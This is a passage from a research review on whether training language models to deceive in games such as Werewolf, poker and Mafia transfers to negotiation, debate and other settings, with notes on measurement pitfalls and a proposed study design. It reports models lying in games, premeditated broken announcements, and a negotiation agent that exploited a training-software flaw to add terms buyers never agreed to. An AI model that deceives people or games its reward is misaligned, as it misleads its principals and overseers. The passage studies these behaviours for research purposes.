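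Inexperienced players running a firm usually ignore the rival. They choose output 2 if their costs are high and 4 if they are low, which reveals their costs. With experience, players with high costs learn to imitate low-cost firms by choosing 4. A rival who can't tell the two apart stays out of the market, because the expected payoff is 250 points for staying out and 187 for entering.

A high-cost firm that imitates low-cost firms by choosing an output of 4 is deceiving its rivals while they still take that output as a sign of low costs. Once almost every firm chooses 4, rivals can't infer a firm's costs from it, and the high-cost firm is only withholding information.

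Cooper and Kagel then changed the rival's payoffs. A rival who couldn't tell the firms apart now expected 350 points from entering and, as before, 250 from staying out, so a low-cost firm could no longer rely on an output of 4 to keep the rival out. It had to choose a higher output, typically 6, that a high-cost firm could not profitably copy. The strategic move was to hide high costs in the first game and to prove low costs in the second, but both require the player to work out what the rival will infer.

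The participants were mostly undergraduates, usually in sessions of 12 to 16 people. They played 24 rounds of the first game and came back about a week later for eight more. The payoffs then changed without warning. Some participants had instructions that described the game in terms of firms, costs and output, while others had instructions that used only "A players", "B players" and numbers.

| First eight rounds after the change | Neutral wording | Business wording |
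|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firms that chose a higher output (5 or more) | 7% | 35% |
| Low-cost firms that stayed at 4 | 88% | 60% |
| Compared with beginners at the second game | Less strategic | Almost three times as strategic |

Experience of the first game helped under the business wording but hurt under the neutral wording. Practice at deceiving doesn't explain the difference, because the group that adapted worse had deceived more. Just before the change, at least 77% of high-cost firms were imitating low-cost ones under the neutral wording, compared with 58% under the business wording.

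The benefit is less certain than the table suggests. When Cooper and Kagel allowed for differences in how rivals responded, the estimated advantage over beginners in the first eight rounds halved and was no longer statistically significant, though it was significant in later rounds. The beginners were also an imperfect control because they had not practised any game, so experienced players could have benefited from knowing the screens and payoff tables. That familiarity alone can't explain the gain, however, because the group with neutral wording had it too and did worse than the beginners.

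Cooper and Kagel suggest that familiar terms help people see the game from their rival's point of view. They compare this with a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 10% of people solve it when the rule concerns letters and numbers, but a majority solved it when the psychologist Peter Wason used an everyday rule.

Meaningful labels can also hinder transfer. In another experiment, Cooper and Kagel rescaled the payoffs, flipped the tables and had the firms choose prices instead of quantities, which left the game mathematically the same. Individuals who saw the labels change paused in their learning, compared with players who saw the same changes to the tables but kept the same neutral labels. Pairs of players who made decisions together did not pause, and their conversations show that they recognised the game as essentially unchanged. *Learning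 and Transfer in Signaling Games* (Cooper and Kagel 2004, published in 2008) describes an earlier experiment that also changed the payoffs and the layout, and in which transfer was considerable but incomplete.

All these games involve the same decision about what an output or a price reveals. Cooper and Kagel doubt that the skill would carry over to a different game, such as one about workers who use education to signal their ability, because players probably wouldn't see the connection. Werewolf and poker look even less alike than those games do.

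### Lying to someone's face

None of these experiments involves lying in words, but Wright, Berry and Bird (2012) studied that skill directly. In their competitive task, 51 adults made true and false statements about their opinions and judged whether each other's statements were true. People who were better at spotting lies also tended to make statements that others found hard to classify as true or false. Wright and colleagues suggest that a general ability underlies both skills.

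Reasoning models playing Among Us, by contrast, were far ahead at deceiving but not at detecting deception. However, their wins as impostors didn't depend on talk alone, while liars in the human task had only their words and manner.

A link between lying and detecting lies within one task doesn't show that people who lie well in one setting also lie well in others. Someone who lies well about an opinion may be unconvincing when haggling over a car or defending a false alibi under questioning. To test this, researchers would need to have the same people lie in several settings, to different listeners. They would also need to record how often listeners believed those people's true statements, since listeners may believe someone with an honest manner whatever they say. Because Wright and colleagues didn't train anyone, their study can't show whether practice at lying in one setting would help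 in another. The study had 51 people, so the margin of error on the correlation is more than 0.2 either way.

### From people to language models

People seem to transfer a strategic skill when they recognise that the new game calls for it. Poker experts began closer to equilibrium in a simplified poker game, but their experience did not help them in Hide and Seek. In the market-entry game, hiding their costs probably taught players to consider what the other side would conclude, and they later used the same habit to prove their costs. If models are similar, training them to deceive could also improve their honest communication, and a test that counts only successful lies would miss part of the transfer.

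But the human results are a poor basis for predicting what a language model will do. A footballer playing O'Neill's game has probably never heard of it, while a model may have read the rules, the 40% solution and the dispute about the footballers. If it plays the diamond 40% of the time, it may be recalling the answer rather than transferring a skill. Changing the payoffs would make the published answer wrong, but a model could still recognise the type of game and calculate the new answer.

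Models may also fail for different reasons than people do. The footballers mostly didn't see the connection with penalties, but Foster's models had trouble randomising even when he gave them the probabilities. Explaining the resemblance between two games might therefore help a person more than a model.

Training can also damage a model in ways that have no obvious counterpart in people. The model that Yuan and colleagues trained against a fixed poker expert scored zero at every other game they tested, whereas a poker professional can still follow the rules of a new card game. But researchers can train identical copies of a model on different games and compare them, which avoids a problem with studying professionals, who may have been different from the start.

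## Prompt format, knowledge of the rules and framing

If one of several identical copies of a model does better in a new game after training, the improvement may not be a gain in deceptive skill. The model may have learned to write legal moves, its pretraining data may already have covered the new game, or the wording of the new task may have made it more likely to deceive. Comparing it with a control-trained model removes these factors only if both kinds of training affected them equally.

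### Learning to make legal moves

A small improvement in following the format can look like a large improvement in play, because one illegal move often loses the whole game. Suppose a game takes eight moves, and a model wins half of the games it finishes. If each of its moves has a 90% chance of being legal, the share of games it finishes is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

and it wins about 22% of all its games. If training raises the legal-move rate to 99%, it finishes 92% of its games and wins 46%. Its win rate has more than doubled, although it chooses its moves no better than before. Almost any game can teach this, which may be why tic-tac-toe training helped so much at Truth and Deception.

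Strong models can have the same problem. *ChessArena* (2025) reports unreadable answers, illegal moves and the quality of moves separately. In the standard mode, only 47.3% of the moves by OpenAI's o3 were legal, and nearly all the rest failed because the software couldn't read the answer. In a mode called Blindfold, 90.6% were legal. The quality of the legal moves hardly differed, with top-move rates of 78.6% in the standard mode and 77.2% in Blindfold. A win rate alone could have made o3 look like a much better player in Blindfold.

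Listing the legal moves in the prompt raised GPT-4.1's legal-move rate from 71.8% to 93.4% in ChessArena's Blitz mode. Models in *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also had a complete list, but still made more illegal moves in Connect Four and chess than in tic-tac-toe. A model that makes only legal moves in a simple source domain may therefore fail in a more complicated target domain for reasons unrelated to deception.

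Dropping the games with illegal moves doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the errors cluster in particular situations. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on the board game Ludo, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall but 43% when the dice would carry a piece past the finish. Dropping the errors would remove many of these positions from its score. *LLM CHESS* (2025) leaves out games with such failures when the opponent plays at random and includes them when the opponent is a chess engine. Reporting scores with and without these games for the same opponent would show how much of a result depends on the format.

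### Layout and software

The order and names of the options can also change a model's choices. An older study by Sclar and colleagues, cited in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), found that changes in spacing, capitals and separators could move a single model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

Current models still have this weakness. When Foster had models answer his guessing game without reasoning first, Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 points less often when its label was J than when it was F. Nemotron chose an action 48 points more often when its label was Z than when it was W. After reasoning, the order of the options mattered mainly when the payoffs favored neither option. Foster could detect these biases because he used 12 equivalent versions of each prompt. By contrast, the main experiment in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction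 in LLM Agents* (2026) always listed option A before option B. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, A was the cooperative choice, so a bias toward A would look like cooperation.

The software that runs a game can make moves that the model never chose. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven models play four games and an auction, with a limit on reply length. Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software silently entered a fixed move for them. In the bluffing game, this happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns, and the fixed move was never a bluff. In the auction, the software substituted the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to play ideally.

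These substitutes distorted a comparison between games. In the recorded data, ratings in the bluffing game had a correlation of −0.81 with ratings in a game about predicting a partner's confidence, which suggested a trade-off between the two skills. After Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the invalid data, only four models were left, and the correlation was −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to 0.85. The corrected data therefore can't show whether the two skills are related.

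A test of transfer should use several equivalent layouts and report the legal-move rate for each. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the model gives each move in two notations and the researchers score both. A gain that appears only in the training layout probably comes from learning the format.

A transfer study should also include a comparison model trained on format alone. For poker, this model could learn to imitate random legal moves written in the same format as the deception-trained model's moves. Rewarding it for any legal move would work less well, because it might learn to fold every hand. If the deception-trained model does no better than the format-trained model in the target domain, learning the format is enough to explain its gain.

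### Knowing one game and not another

Models are trained on a great deal of text about poker and much less about obscure games. This can make scores on two famous games correlate across models, because a model trained on more text about one has probably been trained on more text about the other.

In a training experiment, the copies of the model were pretrained on the same text, so subtracting one copy's score from the other's removes most of the advantage that comes from written advice about a game. But the training may also teach a model to use that advice better. The model would then improve at poker but not at an unfamiliar game that requires the same deception, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the skill transfers only to poker.

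A model can know much more about one version of a game than another. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested models' knowledge of official Pokémon games and of versions altered by fans. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 100% of the questions about the official games and 29% of those about the altered ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 95% and 12%. These scores measure knowledge of the games, not skill at playing them, but in *lmgame-Bench* (2025), models that could reproduce more of the script of the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* also played it better.

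One way to reduce the advantage is to disguise the game. *lmgame-Bench* replaces characters' names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and paraphrases the story. Tic-tac-toe can become a game in which players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 9 and try to collect three that add up to 15. This game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. According to *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models could often adapt to such versions. But a model that recognises the disguised game can still use positions it remembers.

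A model's score can drop after renaming for reasons other than reliance on memory. In a test that didn't involve games, *ALIAS* (2026) renamed parts of 111 formal descriptions of software. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, mostly because the grading required names the task had never mentioned. When the grading instead checked how the descriptions behaved, the drop was only 3.1 points and could have been due to chance.

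Changing the rules is a stronger test than changing the names, because it changes the right answer. In Kuhn poker, for example, cutting the bet to half the ante lowers the rate at which the second player should bluff with the jack from a third to a fifth. A player that still bluffs a third of the time may be recalling the standard solution, while one that switches to a fifth has at least adapted the calculation.

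### Games that nobody has played before

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, used a program to generate new two-player betting games related to poker, each with a random combination of features such as auctions, extra draws and chances to look at an opponent's cards. The program rejects games that are too long or too favourable to one seat, and accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates. The researchers chose 50 that differed widely. In one, players start with three cards from a deck of eight, can risk a chip to peek at an opponent's card, and lose three points at the end for each king they hold.

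A model is very unlikely to have read the solution to such a game, but it can still apply what it has read about poker in general. Shadarevian and colleagues intended this because they wanted to measure how well models use strategic knowledge in a new setting.

Twelve models played over 40,000 matches. Format had little effect, because every prompt listed the legal actions and the software replaced an unreadable answer with a random legal action in at most 0.33% of moves. GPT-6 Astra came first, though its lead over the next three models could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B came last by a wide margin.

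The ranking predicted how models did elsewhere:

| Other games | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten newly generated betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten generated games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation | 0.95 |

Models that generally give better answers might also play better, so Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for the models' scores on LMArena, a general-capability leaderboard. The correlation with the six further games was still 0.90, but with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

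Familiarity with the best-known small poker games doesn't seem to explain the ranking, because games more like Kuhn or Leduc poker did not reproduce it more closely than games less like them. But unfamiliar rules could still have made every model play worse by the same amount, since that would leave the ranking unchanged.

*GENSTRAT* is better evidence for a general skill at strategy than for a general skill at deception. Its betting games involve no conversation, and weaker models lost mainly because they misjudged the strength of their hands. Reasoning about the opponent was not associated with bigger gains in the games where the opponent mattered most. Strategic skill could also produce a correlation between poker and negotiation that has nothing to do with lying. Adjusting for a test of general knowledge, as *SocialGym* does in its rankings, may not be enough to remove that correlation.

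### One game told as different stories

The wording of a prompt can change how often a model deceives, even when the game stays the same. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, each player secretly receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The opponent can challenge the claim. The researchers described the rules in three ways and counted how often players with a 3 or lower claimed a higher number.

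| Bluffs with a low number | Original wording | Formal wording | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

Claude Haiku looks far more deceptive than GPT-4o-mini under the original wording, and slightly less deceptive under the other two. A comparison of how often models bluff can therefore depend on which description the researchers choose. It isn't clear what caused the change, because the other two wordings left out both the word "bluff" and the example of one, and also added the range of legal claims in each round.

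Earlier researchers gave similar warnings. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite a 2024 study by Lorè and Heydari as showing that models' play depends strongly on the context in the prompt, and that models differ in how much they respond to the game's structure.

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the story on a larger scale. Five players go on a series of missions, and before each one they secretly choose to be a cooperator or a defector. They then put cards into a shared pile without revealing who played which. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage if the cooperators don't identify any of them. The researchers presented the game through ten different stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company that can deny claims for profit. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games.

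| Share of choices to cooperate | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Parenting | All ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 95% | 75% | 78% |
| Gemma3-12B | 92% | 31% | 76% | 83% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 23% | 22% | 20% |

The same framing can have opposite effects on different models. Qwen2.5 nearly always defected in the fantasy version and rarely in the finance version, while Gemma3-12B did the reverse. After training on a fantasy game, Qwen2.5 would probably deceive much less in an insurance task than in the game, however well its skill had transferred.

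Olson and colleagues scored willingness to defect, success at sabotage and accuracy of accusations separately, which revealed differences between models that a single deception score would hide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least willing to defect but the most successful when it did, winning nearly half of those games. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most willing to defect and the best at identifying defectors.

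Claude's success rate is less certain than it looks, because it defected so rarely. If each story had the minimum of 30 games, Claude would have defected in about 50 missions, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If it made the same number of choices in each story, over 90% of its defections came from two of them, the fantasy quest and a reversed story about criminals, in which the defectors appear to side with the police. Its success in those two stories may be weak evidence of how well it would deceive in a hospital or an insurance company.

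In LieCraft, models that were better at identifying defectors also tended to be better at sabotage. This resembles the link that Wright and colleagues found in people, and differs from the pattern among models playing Among Us. But a defector's success depends partly on the cards. Even if all five players cooperate as well as they can, they get three sabotage cards by bad luck in about 9% of missions, so a lone defector may escape suspicion without saying anything clever.

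Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also have a large effect. When Taylor and Bergen added the reminder that "lying is morally wrong" to the prompt of a competitive game, 8 of the 18 models misreported their actions significantly less often. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misreporting altogether, while Llama 3 70B still misreported often. The layout of the prompt is unlikely to explain this, because Taylor and Bergen balanced 48 different orderings of the options and payoffs.

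They also found that models with higher scores on a test of causal reasoning changed their behaviour more between a game in which misreporting could pay and one in which every payoff was zero (correlation 0.57). If better reasoning is the cause, training on an honest strategy game could also change when a model deceives.

Even the size of the payoffs may affect how a model plays. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change which strategy is best, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling payoffs changed cooperation rates in five commercial models. Foster found only small average effects when he rescaled the payoffs in his guessing game, and Olson and colleagues found little change in most of the open models they tested. The effect evidently depends on the model and the game, so researchers should check for it in each new test.

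### When refusing looks like failing

A model that declines to lie in a business negotiation but lies well in Werewolf has not necessarily failed to transfer its skill. The number of successful deceptions depends on both willingness and skill:

successful deceptions = how often the model lies × how often its lies work

In an invented example, half of a model's lies succeed in every setting, but its willingness to lie varies.

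| Invented example | Lies | Lies that work | Successful deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Business negotiation, before Werewolf training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Business negotiation, after Werewolf training | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Only the model's willingness to lie changed, both between Werewolf and business and after the training. A researcher who looked at just the last column might wrongly conclude that the model is nine times worse at deceiving in business than in Werewolf, and that deceptive skill transferred after the training because successful deceptions rose by 15 points.

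Olson and colleagues found some evidence that willingness to deceive and skill at deception can change separately. They edited open models to make them less likely to refuse requests. The edited Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often but were worse at achieving their goals. Unless the editing also damaged other abilities, refusals had not been masking greater skill at deception in these models.

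An honest answer can also come from a lack of skill. Olson and colleagues report that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled with the game, and that some announced that they were defectors. A small model that reveals the lowest price it would accept in a negotiation may do so because it tends to answer honestly, or because it failed to infer that the price was worth hiding.

To tell whether a model lacks the skill to deceive or just doesn't use it, researchers could present the same negotiation once as a real business deal and once as a party game, with identical payoffs and the same listener. A model that lies well in the party game but declines to lie in the business version has the skill and doesn't use it there. If a model's lies fail even in the party game, it probably lacks the skill for that kind of negotiation.

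The researchers would also need to control which lies they compare. A cautious model may lie only when success is likely, which would make it look more skilful than a model that lies all the time. Telling every model to make the same false claim, such as that a rival buyer has offered $8,000, would remove most of this difference. Some models would still refuse, and the researchers should report those refusals separately rather than count them as failed lies.

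## Opponents, roles and the design of a fair test

Even when a test controls for format and wording, a model's score depends on whom it plays against. The same bluff can make money against one opponent and lose it against another, so a test with a single opponent can make a player look like a good or bad deceiver depending on which opponent is chosen.

### The same bluff against different opponents

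Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the jack and bets. The opponent is equally likely to hold the king or the queen, always calls with the king, and folds the queen with probability f. A call costs the bettor 2 chips and a fold wins 1, so the average result of the bluff is

½ × (−2) + ½ × (f × 1 − (1 − f) × 2) = 1.5f − 2

Checking and then folding to any bet loses 1 chip. If the opponent always folds the queen, bluffing loses half a chip on average, half a chip less than checking. If the opponent never folds it, bluffing loses 2 chips, 1 more than checking. The two choices are equally good when the opponent folds the queen two thirds of the time, as an equilibrium opponent does.

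The next table compares three players who always bet the king but differ in how often they bet the jack. It gives each player's average result, in chips, when they hold either card.

| How often the player bets the jack | Opponent never folds the queen | Opponent always folds the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +0.25 | 0 |
| A third of the time | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Always | −0.25 | +0.25 |

A player who never bluffs does best against an opponent who never folds, and a player who always bluffs does best against one who always folds. A player who bluffs a third of the time is never the best of the three, but wins the same amount however often the opponent folds the queen. Exploiting an opponent's mistakes is therefore a different skill from being hard to exploit, and a win rate against one opponent mostly measures how well a player exploits mistakes. Researchers measure how exploitable a player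 is by estimating how much the best possible opponent could win from it. Calculating this amount exactly is impractical in full Texas Hold'em, so *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) uses a search tool that gives a lower bound.

Rankings also reverse in larger games. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026) compares two computed strategies for poker tournaments. One did better than the other against two language models but worse, by up to $100.80 per hand, against simple programs that rarely went all in.

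### Self-play and fixed opponents

The choice of opponent also affects what a model learns. Liu and colleagues trained versions of their model against fixed opponents as well as through self-play. The version trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite won none of its games against that opponent after 16 training steps, 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384. The self-play model won 50.9% to 52.3% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

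Liu and colleagues take the rise in the model's win rate against Gemini to 62.5% as a sign that it was exploiting Gemini rather than continuing to learn. But a model that was improving generally would also win more often against a fixed opponent. A self-play model should stay near 50% because its opponent is almost as good. The win rates against Gemini are also all multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from very few games.

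Tests outside the games are better evidence. The next table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge.

| Training on Kuhn poker | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Against Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Self-play | 43.4 |

Only self-play improved the model's reasoning outside the game. The reasoning benchmarks don't involve deception, so the result doesn't show that self-play would make skill at deception transfer more widely.

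Training a model in a single seat can work better than self-play. In experiments by He and colleagues, it produced the most stable gains, although reinforcement learning then did not improve the hidden side's play against an opponent it had not faced in training.

### Buyers that a seller has never met

Tabacof and Joglekar designed their negotiation study to detect this kind of narrow learning. They trained their sellers against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against two unseen buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra from the same model family and Claude Sonnet 5 from a different company. If a seller improved only against Terra, that would suggest it had learned the habits of GPT models.

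Every seller negotiated over the same 64 sets of private values in each of nine settings, against each of the two buyers. All sellers therefore faced the same 1,152 negotiations, and none could score higher just by getting easier deals.

The results for the smallest seller show why Tabacof and Joglekar needed a second buyer. When they trained this seller at ten times their lowest learning rate, its average score rose by a modest 0.050, but it scored 0.175 higher against Terra than against Claude. For other versions of the same size, that gap was between 0.032 and 0.079. Because the study used only one buyer from each model family, it can't show whether the seller had adapted to GPT models in general or just happened to suit Terra.

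This seller had also learned to exploit a flaw in the training software. During training, a seller could add terms while accepting an offer, and the deal would close on terms the buyer had never proposed. In the test, 56% of this seller's acceptances included extra terms, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers, but the test software ignored those terms. If the test software had shared the flaw, the seller would have scored higher against any buyer, including one it had never faced.

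The study has no scripted seller for comparison, such as one that repeats a fixed offer until the buyer accepts. Tabacof and Joglekar point out that such a seller would show how much of the score a fixed strategy can achieve.

### People, language models and equilibrium players

Only a test on people can show whether a model deceives people, but such tests are slow. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), the poker program Libratus took 20 days to play its match against four professionals. People also tire and learn during a test, so the same person may play differently against two models.

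With language models as opponents, researchers can run thousands of games and give every trained model an identical opponent. The results show only whether a model can deceive those particular opponents, so the test should include opponents from several model families.

A match against an opponent that plays close to equilibrium mainly reveals plain mistakes. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against such a program, and all of them played far worse than it did. These results are therefore weak evidence about the models' skill at deception.

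The rules of a test can also favour one kind of skill. *Game Arena* instructs models in its poker matches to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. Both players see each other's cards after every hand, even if one folded. This helps a model learn how its opponent plays but also exposes every successful bluff, which would normally stay hidden. A player who bluffs too often would do worse under these rules than in ordinary poker.

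A player's seat also affects its chance of winning. In Liu and colleagues' self-play run, the first player won 42.7% of games at the start and 62.4% by the end. Both players were always the same model, so the advantage moved from the second seat to the first as the model improved. Illegal moves may explain the early figure, because the first player has the first chance to make one. Researchers can't correct for a shifting advantage by subtracting a fixed amount, so every model should play each seat equally often.

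### Comparing plans with announcements

A win doesn't show that the winner deceived anyone. One alternative is to compare what a model privately plans with what it tells the others. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then chose its action. If the action differed from the announcement, the researchers checked whether the plan had differed from it too:

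premeditation rate = broken announcements that also contradicted the plan / all broken announcements

When every player in a group was the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another. The rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. How often a model deceives in one game therefore poorly predicts how often it will in another. Where models broke almost all their announcements, over 90% of the breaks were premeditated.

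But a broken announcement isn't always strategic deception. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each player earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. If only one player orders the expensive meal, that player earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8.

Groups of GPT-5.2 mostly announced the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. Groups of Llama did the reverse and earned 2.99. Both went against more than 96% of their announcements, but Llama's false announcements don't seem to have served any goal.

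False announcements raised a player's score only when another player acted on them. One Llama in a group with four copies of Claude averaged 0.02 points per round, while the Claudes averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the Claudes announced that they would, but the Claudes then ordered the expensive one. When a single Claude played with four copies of GPT-5.2, both models made false announcements about 90% of the time in the first round, but neither acted on the other's, and every player earned 2.00. Claude would therefore have looked like a skilful deceiver in a test with only Llama as the listener and a poor one in a test with only GPT-5.2.

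The private plans are also imperfect evidence of intention. Shi and colleagues warn that a plan is text the model wrote and may not reflect how it chose its action. Their prompt also asked for the planned action and announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

### How easily a detector finds the deceiver

Another approach is to measure how often an observer can identify the deceiver. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4o agents play 35 games of Mafia and compared them with 28 games between people. GPT-4-Turbo read the public discussion and tried to name the two mafia members. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than the people.

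The evidence for this is weak. The percentages come from 111 and 87 transcripts, but many are the same game cut off after different days. Even if the transcripts were independent, the margin of error on the 6-point difference would be about 14 points. Random guessing would also succeed slightly more often in the human games, which had fewer players on average. The detector beat guessing by 14.5 points for models and 18.3 for people, so the gap shrinks to less than 4 points. By day four, the models were easier to detect than the people, though only 17 games lasted that long.

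The models also wrote much longer messages than the people, about 110 words compared with 6, so the detector may have been responding to style. The detector's success also depends on the innocent players. When villagers sound as suspicious as the mafia, the mafia is harder to find even if its members are no better at deceiving. A fairer comparison would have people and models take turns playing the mafia among the same villagers, with the same limit on message length.

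### Role labels and lies

Kao and colleagues count everything a mafia member says as a lie, but a werewolf or mafia member can say many true things, such as who voted for whom. A villager can also make a false accusation in good faith.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, studied the difference between recognising a role and detecting a lie. They analysed 5,404 speeches from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models, and did not check whether any of the statements were true. A simple text classifier could tell the werewolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same kind of classifier could tell villagers with special powers, such as the Seer, from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although both are on the same side. Players with different roles talk about different things, and a classifier can recognise those topics without detecting lies.

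Cui and colleagues therefore compared ordinary werewolves only with ordinary villagers. The werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. Their apparent greater use of emotional language depended almost entirely on the Chinese word *tai*, meaning "too". One werewolf, for example, had called two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", which expresses doubt rather than emotion.

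The choice of judge also changed the results. Five language models guessed the speaker's side from a single speech, and their accuracy on the same set of speeches ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%, where chance would be 50%. One of them, GLM, was right on 73.1% of the speeches for which it gave a usable answer, but on 70.2% when unusable answers counted as errors. A transfer study that relies on judges should use several and treat unusable answers the same way for every model.

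To identify lies, researchers have to compare each statement with the record of the game and with what the speaker knew at the time. To find out whether a lie worked, they can privately ask the listeners what they believe before and after hearing it. They should ask each question in a copy of the game and end that copy after the listener answers, because the question could make the listener suspicious.

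### One complete test

A complete test would train four identical copies of a model in different ways:

| Model | Training | Gains that a comparison with the werewolf model would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | Plays only werewolves | |
| Villager | Plays only villagers in the same game | Knowing the game, accusing others, winning votes |
| Cooperative | Plays a conversation game with private information but no reason to deceive | General skill at conversation and planning |
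| Format | Imitates random legal moves and neutral messages | Producing legal, readable moves |

The villager model is the most important control. If the werewolf model beats the other two controls but not the villager model, practice at persuasion is enough to explain its gain. Villagers sometimes lie too, for example when the Seer denies being the Seer, so the researchers should count the false statements each model makes during training.

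The three models that learn by playing should train on the same number of games and write similar amounts of text. They should also begin with win rates near 50%, so that each has both wins and losses to learn from. Each model would be less likely to learn one opponent's habits if it trained against several.

Each of the four models would then play poker, bargain and debate, in at least two formats and against opponents it has never met.

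In poker, the opponents should include a program that never folds the queen, one that always folds it, one that plays an equilibrium strategy, and several language models. If Werewolf training only makes a model bluff more often, the model will win more from the program that always folds and lose more to the one that never does. A model that has become better at choosing when to bluff should learn to bluff more against the program that always folds and less against the other.

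In the bargaining test, the players should negotiate over several items, once with free-form messages and once with offers only. The buyers should come from at least two model families. The researchers should record each buyer's beliefs about what the seller wants and include a scripted seller to measure how well a fixed strategy does.

In debate, each model should defend both true and false answers against the same opponent, and its win rates for the two should be reported separately. At least two language models and a small group of people should judge the debates.

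The four models start out identical, so their scores before training cancel out of the transfer formula. Transfer is then the werewolf model's score after training minus the control's.

### How many games the test needs

For a game that ends in a win or a loss, the number of games needed per model is

games = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the win rate and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5-point difference around a win rate of 50%,

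games = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

He and colleagues' results for each side are based on 360 games per model. With that many games, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 10 points or more, but they would detect a real 5-point difference only about a quarter of the time.

More games can't remove the variation between training runs. The spread in held-out win rates among He and colleagues' ten lighter runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2 points after allowing for luck in the games. At that level, a test with one training run per model would detect a 5-point difference less than half the time, even with unlimited games. With five runs of each model, detecting that difference would take about 3,150 games per model, or 630 per run. Their main recipe varied more between runs, so it could require many more runs.

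Testing four models in three domains would then take about 37,800 games, fewer than the almost 52,000 in He and colleagues' main training run. This is enough to measure the average difference in each domain. Dividing the games among three opponents and two formats leaves each model about 525 games per combination in each domain, enough at best to reliably detect differences of about 9 points or more.

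Comparing the werewolf model with three controls in three domains also gives nine chances of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The researchers should therefore choose the main comparisons before seeing any results, as Tabacof and Joglekar did, and correct for their number.

### Removing luck from poker

Poker results can stay uncertain even after hundreds of thousands of hands. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* reports that its program won a 900,000-hand match by an average of 13.5 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. The uncertainty was 36.7 thousandths either way, so the program could easily have been the weaker player.

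Paired deals remove some of the luck. *Game Arena* plays each deal twice and swaps the two models' cards for the second hand, so each gets the same good and bad cards. In the transfer test, all four models should play the same deals against the same opponents. If two models' results on the same deal have a correlation of 0.4, pairing reduces the number of hands needed by 40%. The same method works in bargaining and debate, where every model can face the same private values or questions.

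A correction method called AIVAT removes more of the luck by estimating how much each card helped or hurt a player:

corrected result = actual result − luck

luck = expected result after the card − expected result before it

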